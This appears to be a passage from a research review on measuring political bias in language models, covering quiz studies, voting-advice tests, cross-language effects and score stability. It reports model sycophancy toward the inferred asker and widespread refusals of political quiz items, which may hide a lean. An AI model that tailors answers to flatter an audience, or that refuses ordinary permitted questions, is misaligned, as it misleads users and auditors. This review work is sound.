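- how closely their wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, based on 1,000 typical two-word phrases for each party;
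- whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right, as judged by GPT-4o mini;
- how positively they wrote about 290 public figures, such as politicians, judges and journalists;
- their scores on three political quizzes, with ten runs of each.

On all four, the chat models leaned left on average. Rozado then standardized each measurement and took the mean:

z = (model's result − average result) / standard deviation

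Index = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, had the weakest lean, followed by Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the strongest.

The index is useful for ranking models, but it can't show how far any of them is from neutral, because a z-score of 0 only means that a model is average for the group. The evidence for a leftward lean comes from the four separate measurements. Rozado also accepts that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

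Researchers with other political sympathies have found a lean in the same direction, so the publisher's politics are not a good reason to dismiss the findings. A bigger problem for this report is that partisan language is a poor indicator of humanitarian liberalism. Republicans use the phrase "religious freedom" much more than Democrats do, so a model that often defends religious freedom would look more Republican, even though it would be supporting one of the main principles of humanitarian liberalism.

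Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reused the prompts from an earlier study by Rozado to test whether chatbots had moved right under the Trump administration. The researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and Pew's Political Typology Quiz, which sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked every question three times. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of center.

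That conclusion does not account for refusals. Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4, which had regularly answered. Both companies may have reduced their models' visible political lean by having them decline to answer, and a comparison of quiz scores would not show this.

Two chatbots built for conservative users got very different results. Arya, from the social network Gab, fell in the "faith and flag conservative" group. Truth Search, from Trump's company Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but gave liberal answers on both axes of the Political Compass. It runs on technology from the search company Perplexity, and the choice of sources evidently did little to change its answers.

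### The Swedish exception

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They had the models write speeches, opinion pieces, social media captions and other texts instead of asking for their opinions. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from voting advice applications, with 77 writing tasks, and worded each combination neutrally, positively and negatively. This produced 148,302 requests across the six models.

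Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every text on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from 2 (only arguments in favor) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on a proposal was its average score across the neutral requests. The researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 proposals, and they calculated the mean absolute difference between each model and each party.

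All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a center-left party, but by margins too small to rule out chance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as evidence that most models are centrist, with Grok as the exception.

The distances are only weak evidence for that. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts and scored 0 would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The measured distances all fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. A balanced model would also be closest to the party with the mildest opinions, whatever those opinions were.

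The requests also encouraged agreement. For example, one neutral request was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favor of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favor of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a proposal from the opposite side. They also averaged 0.63 in favor of imprisoning children. A model that argues for whatever the user mentions will end up near the middle on any list that mixes left-wing and right-wing proposals.

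The study is still good evidence about what users get when they ask for help with writing, and about differences between models, since all six received the same requests. GPT wrote balanced texts on most proposals, and Grok was clearly to the right of the others on several that bear on humanitarian liberalism:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
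| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |

Claude was 1.72 points from both the socialist Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. Grok was 1.92 points from the Left Party and 1.57 from the Sweden Democrats.

Another explanation Bruinsma and colleagues give for the lack of a lean is that Swedish politics is further left than American politics. They point to a similar study in the United States, which found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. This suggests that writing tasks do not always hide a lean. But the number of parties also matters, because a slight lean makes a model visibly closer to one of two parties, while eight parties require 28 comparisons and a gap must be much larger to stand out.

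Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested the voting advice of five models with 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. When the profiles contained left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party. The profiles supplied the views, and the models only had to match them with a party. The recommendations are therefore better evidence of what the models have learned about Japanese parties than of their own political positions, although an American might see them as extreme left-wing bias.

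### Models from different countries

Most of these studies concentrate on American models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures rather than answer political questions, and repeated this in as many of the six official United Nations languages as the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model read each description and judged what the writer thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

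The researchers had labeled each figure with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalization, so they could compare the average ratings for each position. Western models rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favorably, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively unfavorably. Russian models rated figures associated with Russia and the Soviet Union relatively favorably.

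The contrast was sharpest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. Most of the figures the American models rated much more highly were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while most of those the Chinese models rated more highly were Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

These differences are relative, because the researchers subtracted each region's average rating. Only two models represented the Arab countries. The comparison between China and the United States changes the language along with the country, and language has a strong effect of its own. Han and Liu found in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* that answers to the World Values Survey clustered more by language than by model. The title of the paper by Buyl and colleagues goes further than the paper's results, since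 a model from Moscow could favor Soviet leaders because its creators wanted it to, or simply because Russian texts are favorable to them.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) later gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey. It found much less difference, and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Chinese developers have strong legal and political reasons to control what a model writes about a Hong Kong dissident, but far less reason to care how it rates fairness. On an index of humanitarian liberalism, a Chinese model might therefore answer much like an American one, except on items that name a particular government.

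### Why most models lean liberal

Neuman and colleagues propose four causes:

1. The training text comes disproportionately from urban, university-educated people in Western countries.
2. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training usually follow guidelines from Western organizations, and reward answers that are inclusive and avoid harm.
3. Academic ethics, which models learn from, concentrates on universal principles close to care and fairness.
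4. Companies want to avoid controversy, and appeals to care and fairness provoke less of it than appeals to authority or purity.

Academic ethics is part of the training text, and companies act on their fear of controversy mostly through post-training. Explaining the models' political lean therefore requires estimating how much of it comes from the text and how much from post-training.

Neuman and colleagues compared a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version. The post-trained version was on average 11 percent more liberal over the twelve scales, but the average falls to 3 percent without one scale on sexism, where the difference was 95 percent. The base model strongly agreed with every sexist statement and scored 68 on an authoritarianism scale that runs from 8 to 72, but it also picked the liberal answer to all ten of Pew's questions. This looks more like a model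 that can't really handle questionnaires than one with a conservative outlook.

Rozado compared more models and found a milder lean in base models than in chat models. The base models scored near the center on the quizzes and slightly to the left on the other measurements. He warns that incoherent answers could produce the same pattern. But Santurkar and colleagues, who did not rely on base models' replies, also found that post-training moved models further from conservatives than from liberals. The evidence suggests that pretraining text creates a small lean and post-training makes it larger, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

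Deliberate training can give a model a political lean. Gab did this with Arya, and Rozado's tests included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose answers mostly matched their names. These cases are not evidence that OpenAI or Google trained for a lean on purpose, because the lean in their models could be a side effect of rewarding polite and harmless answers.

Neuman and colleagues also suggest that because a model has no gender, wealth or ethnicity, it may judge from behind the "veil of ignorance" that the philosopher John Rawls recommended, which hides a person's own place in society. The regional differences that Buyl and colleagues found count against this, because models from Saudi Arabia and Russia also lack these traits and should be just as impartial as American ones.

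### The newest models and Grok

*Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which 16 leading models took the same political quiz dozens of times. Fifteen consistently scored on the left, and their answers expressed little trust in corporations or markets. This is weak evidence of humanitarian liberalism, because humanitarian liberalism does not include economic views.

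A test from October 2026 produced a much more dramatic split. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, describes how the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. The models could search the web, and the prompt told them to name one candidate without hedging. Convovo asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model:

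| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of these for the model's usual party | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Share of all answers for that party | 75% | 66% |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not just predicting winners.

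Web search may account for part of the split. Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of its answers and posts or pages from X for 41 percent. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so this follow-up can't isolate the effect of search. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the original question, and OpenAI objected that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

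In Anthropic's latest figures, three Claude 5.5 models scored 99 percent on the company's own test of equal treatment, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The test does not measure whom the models would vote for.

Grok's results show how much a position depends on the version and the instrument:

| Source | Version | Instrument | Grok's position |
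|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Grok Beta | Four methods combined | Slightly left; second-mildest lean of 20 models |
| *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | Grok 2 and 3 | Moral vignettes | Closer to the American public than most newer models |
| Brookings | 2025 version | Political Compass | Well to the right of its earlier score |
| Brookings | 2025 version | Pew typology | "Establishment liberal", on the left |
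| Why Evolution Is True | 2026 version | American voter questions | Closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Grok 4.3 | Swedish writing tasks | Right of five other models on migration, crime and gender |
| Bot Mutiny | Grok 4.7 | Voting advice with web search | Republican in 92 percent of its choices |

Some of this is real change. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. But change over time cannot explain the two Brookings results, which come from the same period and the same prompts. Fixing individual answers may have moved Grok on the subjects that one quiz covers but not on those that the other covers.

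Gemini is just as hard to place. Different versions leaned furthest left in Rozado's ranking, showed no lean in the test by Neuman and colleagues, and received no score at Brookings because of refusals. A model's distance from the public and its rank among other models therefore mean little unless we know which test produced them.

The direction of the results is more dependable. On direct questions about tolerance, equality and harm, most mainstream models are on the liberal side of American opinion, whichever questionnaire researchers use. A high score on an index of humanitarian liberalism is therefore likely, but not certain, because these results hardly cover foreign aid or due process, and a model that puts preventing harm first may score low on free speech.

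## Whether a model's answers are stable

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examined whether the most popular political quiz measures anything stable in a language model. Models gave different answers when they didn't have to pick a listed option, and rewording also changed their answers. The models tested are long out of date. Later studies of newer models have found some kinds of stability, but also more ways to change a score.

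A score might change with any of the following, illustrated here with the free speech item from the invented index ("The state should ban views that many people find offensive"):

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | The researcher sends the same prompt again |
| Wording | The item becomes "The state should permit views that many people find offensive" |
| Option order | "Strongly disagree" comes last instead of first |
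| Answer format | The model writes a paragraph instead of a number |
| Language | The item is in Spanish |
| Length of reply | The model gives twenty arguments instead of five |
| Stage of conversation | The item follows a long discussion about a protest |
| Model version | The developer has released an update |

A score that is stable in one of these respects can be unstable in another. This can happen with runs and wordings because the variance of a model's answers, like that of a panel's, has two parts. For a model, one part is the variance between runs of the same prompt, and the other is the variance between prompts with different wordings.

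Suppose a model agrees with the free speech item 55 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under another. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the total variance is 0.25, and 99 percent of it is between runs of the same prompt. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it agrees every time under the first wording and never under the second. Repeated runs of the same prompt now match, and the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is between prompts.

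Chatterjee and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models from Google and Alibaba, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other settings. When they lowered the temperature of the four largest models, the total variation hardly changed, but more of it came from differences between prompts. Near-perfect agreement between runs at temperature zero is therefore very weak evidence that a model has a settled position.

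A score can also be stable because the model's answers don't depend on the questions. The smallest model in that study, with one billion parameters, stayed near the center of the Compass whatever political role the researchers assigned to it. Exactly half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, the share expected from random answers. On the six-item index, a model that answered at random would average 50 in every language and under every wording.

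### Answer format and length

Röttger and colleagues' finding about forced choice still matters because newer models can also look very different when they write freely. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation that scored the arguments in chatbots' replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

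A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, objects that a model could always mention both sides and still pick the left-wing policy whenever someone made it choose. But few users make a chatbot choose, so a study of forced choices cannot support a claim about open-ended answers, or vice versa.

Whether a model explains itself before answering matters even when the answer is a number. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models. He varied whether they gave reasons before each number, and whether they sampled their answers or always chose the most likely token. He then rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 and measured the models' distance from the public's average answers as a mean squared difference.

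When a Mistral model gave reasons for its answers, its distance from the American public was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 without. For comparison, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. Depending on whether sampling is used, the model therefore looks either about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another, or almost three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

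Libovický also checked whether the models' answers are correlated in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society might also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, across people in each country and across runs of each model, and measured how far apart these sets of correlations were. Countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart from one another. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans' average answers was 1.62 away from Americans on this measure, because its answers were too strongly correlated with one another. A model can therefore match the public's average on an index even if its answers follow an unusual pattern.

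Reply length has a separate effect. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short version, a model chose between two actions, each linked to values such as honesty or privacy. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. Nair and Wang estimated how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values, once from its choices and once from the order of its arguments.

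The two estimates were only weakly correlated in the five small models tested. Preferences based on 10 and 20 arguments also matched each other better than either matched those based on 5. Post-training improved consistency modestly, and the models were more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about public issues such as crime and automation.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the method. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and errors in either estimate pull the correlation towards zero. Repeated long replies from one model, OLMo, did not agree well even with each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a one-word answer about free speech predicts what a model would emphasize in a long essay on it.

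### Repeats, rewordings and reordered options

Newer models are much steadier when the format stays the same. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions as particular people, ten times per person. The study measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The temperature was 0.2, which makes any model's answers more repeatable, and the models were imitating people instead of giving their own answers.

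Antipov describes the strongest evidence of stability, a July 2026 test of 16 models. Unslop, a small lab that makes tools for detecting AI-written text, gave each model the Political Compass 30 times in its standard form and 30 times with the statements reversed. For example, a claim that taxes on the rich are too high became a claim that they are not high enough. The lab also shuffled the questions.

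Repeated runs differed by 0.2 to 1.2 points on a scale that runs to 10, and neither reversing nor shuffling the statements noticeably changed the results. Fifteen models always landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, far from its borders. The test's author, who gives his name only as Viktor, warned that it was not fully rigorous. But reversing the statements is a demanding check, because a model that tended to agree with everything would have moved a long way.

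Levy Yeyati and colleagues found larger effects of wording in their five models, most of them older. They reworded the same quiz by machine-translating it into German and back. In English, this moved four models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. None of them crossed the center and changed label, because they had started at around −5 or −6. A model that started at −1 could have changed label after a shift of similar size.

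The order of the options seems to matter less than it once did. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed the order and found that the average score changed by only 0.03. Across models, scores from the two orders correlated at 0.93 with closed answers and at 0.73 with open ones, so comparisons between models are less reliable with open answers. Varying the order is still worthwhile. Chatterjee and colleagues calculated that a model always picking the first option on the Political Compass would score more than 4 points towards the authoritarian end, whatever the statements were about.

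### Language

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in English, Spanish and French. All five were on the economic left in every language, and all were on the libertarian side except GPT-3.5 in French, which was very slightly authoritarian. Their exact positions were far less stable. GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2 was further left in French, at −7.4, than in English, at −5.7.

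French therefore does not make models more right-wing or more left-wing in general. Even the effect on a single model can depend on the quiz and its wording. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but the gap disappeared both when the researchers reworded the statements and when they used a different quiz, from IDRlabs.

Han and Liu asked four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey, 300 times each, in English, simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan). They compared the full set of answers in two languages with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

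JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the shares of each answer in the two languages, M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no answer appears in both languages.

The divergence was close to zero for most questions and much larger for a minority. Yet answers from different models in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model in English and Chinese. Results were very similar in the two Chinese scripts.

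Language had little effect on most questions but still mattered more than the choice of model. Both can be true partly because a small divergence can reflect an important change. If a model agrees with a statement 60 percent of the time in English and 40 percent in Chinese, the divergence is only 0.03, even though the majority answer has reversed.

Language also affected how easily the models changed their answers. Han and Liu showed them short passages arguing for a conservative or liberal view, such as one on the economic benefits of immigration. The conservative passages had the most effect in English, and the liberal ones in simplified Chinese.

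Such differences may come from training data. Han and Liu cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models had memorized Chinese state propaganda from their training text and that this made their answers more favorable to the government, especially in Chinese. If this is the main cause, users in different countries get different political content, and the language effect is more than translation noise. On an index of humanitarian liberalism, the free speech and due process items would probably be the most affected.

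Other studies find smaller effects. Chatterjee and colleagues tested 14 languages and found that changing the language typically moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass. The effects were about as large for Slovenian and Persian as for French and German. Weeber and colleagues (2026), whom Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite, used 239 statements from voting advice websites and found very few significant differences among five Western European languages. But they had first screened 15 models for robustness and kept only six, which probably removed the models most likely to change their answers.

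### During a conversation

With most questionnaires, a model answers each question once, but real conversations about politics can last much longer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as forming a union at work and a city's decision to protect undocumented migrants. Each scenario has four stages, in which the model reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, says what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and explains what it sacrificed. Three models graded every reply for ten political traits and, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how firmly it took a position. One of the graders, Claude, was also among the models tested.

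Commitment averaged 3.1 for a direct political question and 4.5 during the role-play, with a peak of 4.75 in the third stage. The script explains part of this increase, because it has the model name its non-negotiable demands, which is hard to do without taking a position. The replies also became more sensitive to wording. By the later stages, the spread of trait scores between paraphrases of the same scenario had grown by about 1.1 points on a 0-to-20 scale.

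The models' overall political lean barely changed. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the average shift between the first and last stages was 0.6 points, and the largest was Grok's, at 8.4 points to the right. Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39. These scores probably exaggerate how far left the models lean, since the graders gave 15.5 to a reply that was meant to be balanced.

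A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that this effect differs between models, between releases of the same model, and between system prompts. It may explain why almost none of Grok 4.5's runs in Unslop's test were close to its average on economics, which was slightly left of center. Within each run its answers were consistent, but they favored free markets in half of the runs and took the opposite side in the other half.

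The most likely explanation is that the statements shared a conversation and Grok's first few answers influenced the rest. If Unslop had sent each statement in a separate conversation, an answer about taxes could not have affected the next one about corporations. Some runs may also have reached a different version of the model. In either case, the average is as misleading as the mean of an expert panel split into two camps.

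### From one version to the next

When a model is updated, its answers to different questions can move in opposite directions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how the New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. A single left–right score would have shown only a modest shift to the right.

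Answers can also change without a major release. During the 2024 American election campaign, a team at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost every day. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the traits the models associated with particular candidates changed over time. Such changes may be reasonable when the news changes, so they are weaker evidence of instability than a changed answer about torture would be.

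Researchers cannot assume that a correction for language differences in one version of a model will work for the next. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 was 4.8 points further right in French than in English, but GPT-4o was 0.9 points further left in French and GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further left. Applying GPT-3.5's correction to GPT-5.2 would move its French score another 4.8 points left, widening the gap with English from 1.7 points to 6.5.

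### Who the model thinks is asking

Survey respondents sometimes give answers they think will please the interviewer or make themselves look good, which researchers call socially desirable answering. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel looked for something similar in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 500 Pew poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and changed only what the person asking revealed about themselves. One version of the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

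| Person asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher studying AI | Within 5 points of the share when not stated |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence moved all six models' answers from closer to Democrats' to closer to Republicans'. Some models may have taken it as an instruction to play a conservative Republican. But telling the models that the question came from researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shifted their answers in the same direction, though less, and that sentence is harder to mistake for an instruction to play a role. The progressive sentence had a smaller effect partly because the models' answers were already close to Democrats' on most questions, which left less room to move closer.

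Törnberg and Schimmel argue that even the ordinary prompt is not neutral, because models identify it as a political test and give the left-leaning answer they predict an academic would prefer. When asked to describe the person asking, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of 353 replies, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

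This explanation is plausible but unproven. The models may have attributed their own position to the person asking, since 75 percent is also about how often their own answers were closer to Democrats'. Telling them that a university researcher was asking made almost no difference, which could mean that they had already inferred this or that who is asking doesn't affect their answers.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that models recognize a questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that this changes their answers. To test that directly, researchers would have to hide the same question in an ordinary request. For example, a user could ask for help replying to a cousin who wants the state to ban offensive views. If the model is more tolerant of such views on the questionnaire than in the reply, this may be because it recognized the test, though the change in format could also contribute.

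### Why the direction holds when the scores do not

Unslop found that models kept their positions when it reworded a quiz, while Törnberg and Schimmel reversed models' positions with one sentence. The two results are compatible because an index averages many answers. Changes that push items in different directions mostly cancel out, but a change that pushes every item the same way shifts the average.

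Suppose that rewording an item moves its rescaled score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the items move independently. The standard deviation of the whole index is then:

100 × 0.2 × √(Σwᵢ²) / Σwᵢ

This is 8.5 points for the six-item index but only 2.5 points for a quiz with 62 equally weighted items, which helps explain why the Political Compass gives such steady results. A model that averages 76 on the six-item index would almost always score above 50, so its direction is stable, but its rank could change. If another model averages 70 and its answers vary just as much, the two would come out in the wrong order in about 31 percent of comparisons.

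If a conservative user's introduction instead lowered every item by 0.2, the index would fall by 20 points, and adding items or runs would not reduce the shift. Changing the language of the questions can have either effect. Asking in French moved so many of GPT-3.5's answers in the same direction that most of the model's economic lean disappeared.

The total can also stay the same when single items change a lot. Suppose that a new wording lowers the invented model's score on foreign aid from 1.00 to 0.75 and raises its score on free speech from 0.35 to 0.60. The index stays at 76, but the humanitarian half falls from 94 to 84 and the liberal half rises from 58 to 68. Real models' averages also combine mixed answers. In the largest Google model that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, about 70 percent of answers pointed towards the libertarian left, so nearly a third pointed the other way.

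Researchers who can run each item 50 times would learn more from running ten different prompts five times each, in several languages and with different people asking. Fifty runs of one prompt can estimate the model's average answer to that prompt very precisely, but they cannot show whether another prompt would get the same answer.

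## Whether the score measures values in a model

A model could get almost the same score with every prompt, in every language and from every version, and still lack the values in the index's name. Calling the model humanitarian and liberal depends on an inference:

1. In people, the six items measure humanitarian liberalism.
2. The model answers them as a high scorer does.
3. So the model is humanitarian and liberal.

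Even if the first premise is true of the invented index, the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The items must relate to the construct in the same way in models as in people, and a model's answers must predict something about what it does outside questionnaires. Researchers can avoid both assumptions by defining "humanitarian and liberal" as giving such answers, but then the conclusion only repeats the second premise.

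### Whether the items work the same way in models

A simple check is to compare answers to items worded in opposite directions. People who agree that prisons should treat all inmates decently tend to disagree that the police should be able to lock up suspects without trial. *GYROval* describes research in which the correlation between people's average answers to the two kinds of item was between −0.69 and −0.82, as it should be. In language models it was between +0.61 and +0.81, so more agreement with one kind went with more agreement with the other. Response habits like this one accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models' answers and only 9 to 16 percent in people's.

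The invented index has some protection against indiscriminate agreement, because a model that agrees with every item scores 50 and not 76. But its items could still fail to form a scale in models. If models differ mostly in how readily they agree, the small differences that remain may have little to do with refugees or free speech.

The general requirement is *measurement invariance*, the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in two groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it necessary for any valid comparison between people and models. For each item, researchers fit an equation such as:

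Expected score = a + b × L

Here L is the respondent's level of humanitarian liberalism, from 0 to 1. The intercept, a, is the score of someone with none of it, and the loading, b, is how much the score rises with L. Suppose that these are the true equations for the refugee item:

| Group | Equation | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1 + 0.6 × L | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Models that avoid harsh statements | 0.4 + 0.6 × L | 0.70 | 1.00 |
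| Models that give a stock answer | 0.7 + 0 × L | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A person who scores 0.70 is as humanitarian-liberal as anyone can be. A model that avoids harsh statements gets the same score with a middling level of L. Researchers could still compare it with other models of its kind, because the loading is the same as in people. If a model gives a stock answer, its score contains no information about L.

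Confirmatory factor analysis estimates a and b for every item in both groups and tests whether either differs between the groups. It needs many respondents at different levels of the construct, and too few independent models exist. If either differs, the questionnaire is flawed, or the construct works differently in models or doesn't exist in them.

Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, and GYROval notes that human surveys often fail the test across countries. Others, such as Meuleman and colleagues, reply that ignoring the failure distorts conclusions. Their argument seems to apply to models too, since a doubtful comparison between Sweden and Japan doesn't justify one between Sweden and a chatbot. But the problem affects only claims about the construct. A researcher can still report, without assuming invariance, that a model opposes turning refugees away more strongly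 than the average American does.

### What existing quizzes measure in models

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether quizzes meant to measure the same thing produce consistent results. They gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values. Scores on the three economic axes correlated strongly, at 0.92 between the Compass and 8Values and 0.91 between the Compass and SapplyValues.

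The social axis of the Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, did much worse. It correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' axis for authority, but at 0.72 with its axis for cultural progressivism. In models, a "libertarian" result seems to reflect progressive views on culture more than opposition to state power. This weakens much of the evidence about the liberal half of the index. Many tests have placed models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Compass, but those results reveal little about whether the models would approve of the police locking up suspects without trial.

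The correlations are less certain than they look. The reported significance would require about 70 data points, so the calculation probably counted repeated answers from the same models as independent. Sakhawat and colleagues also report the 0.72 correlation as −0.64 before they aligned the directions of the axes, but reversing an axis should change only the sign. The pattern did not hold when they compared base and post-trained versions of two Llama 3 models. Post-training made both models more progressive on SapplyValues but less libertarian on the Compass.

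Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. Despite its title, the paper tests which changes to a model or prompt alter the model's score, not which items belong together. They further trained each of four small open models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. The neutral text changed the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political text did so in 24.

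Kamal and colleagues argue that the test is suspect because further training on mathematical formulas changes models' scores, whereas seeing formulas doesn't change people's politics. The comparison is a little unfair, because further training alters a model's parameters and may undo part of its post-training, which is a more drastic change than reading makes to a person. Counting significant changes also ignores their size. Still, if training a model to summarize scientific papers can change its score on the Compass, a change in score is poor evidence that anyone changed the model's political content.

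### How models rank values against each other

A questionnaire lets a respondent endorse everything, so two models with the same score may have different priorities. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, a card-sorting method that forces trade-offs. The respondent sorts 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. Because each column has a fixed number of places, with eight in the top one, a habit of agreeing can't affect the result.

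Thirty-five people did the sorting, and Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints among them, which they called "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (8) and "Liberty & Accountability" (5). The sample is small, but the result is some further evidence that humanitarian and liberal priorities don't always go together in people.

Twelve models then ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. The main analysis compared the distances between statements, where two statements are close if they tend to rise and fall together in the rankings. The correlation between a model's distances and the human distances never exceeded 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost identical rankings every time, but its correlation was about zero, while the much less consistent GPT-5.1 had a correlation of 0.11 at temperature zero.

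This comparison has a serious flaw. The human distances come from disagreement between people, but each model's distances come from differences between its own runs, which may be random noise. A model with completely fixed priorities would have no distances to compare, which is why the method could not score two of the Qwen models.

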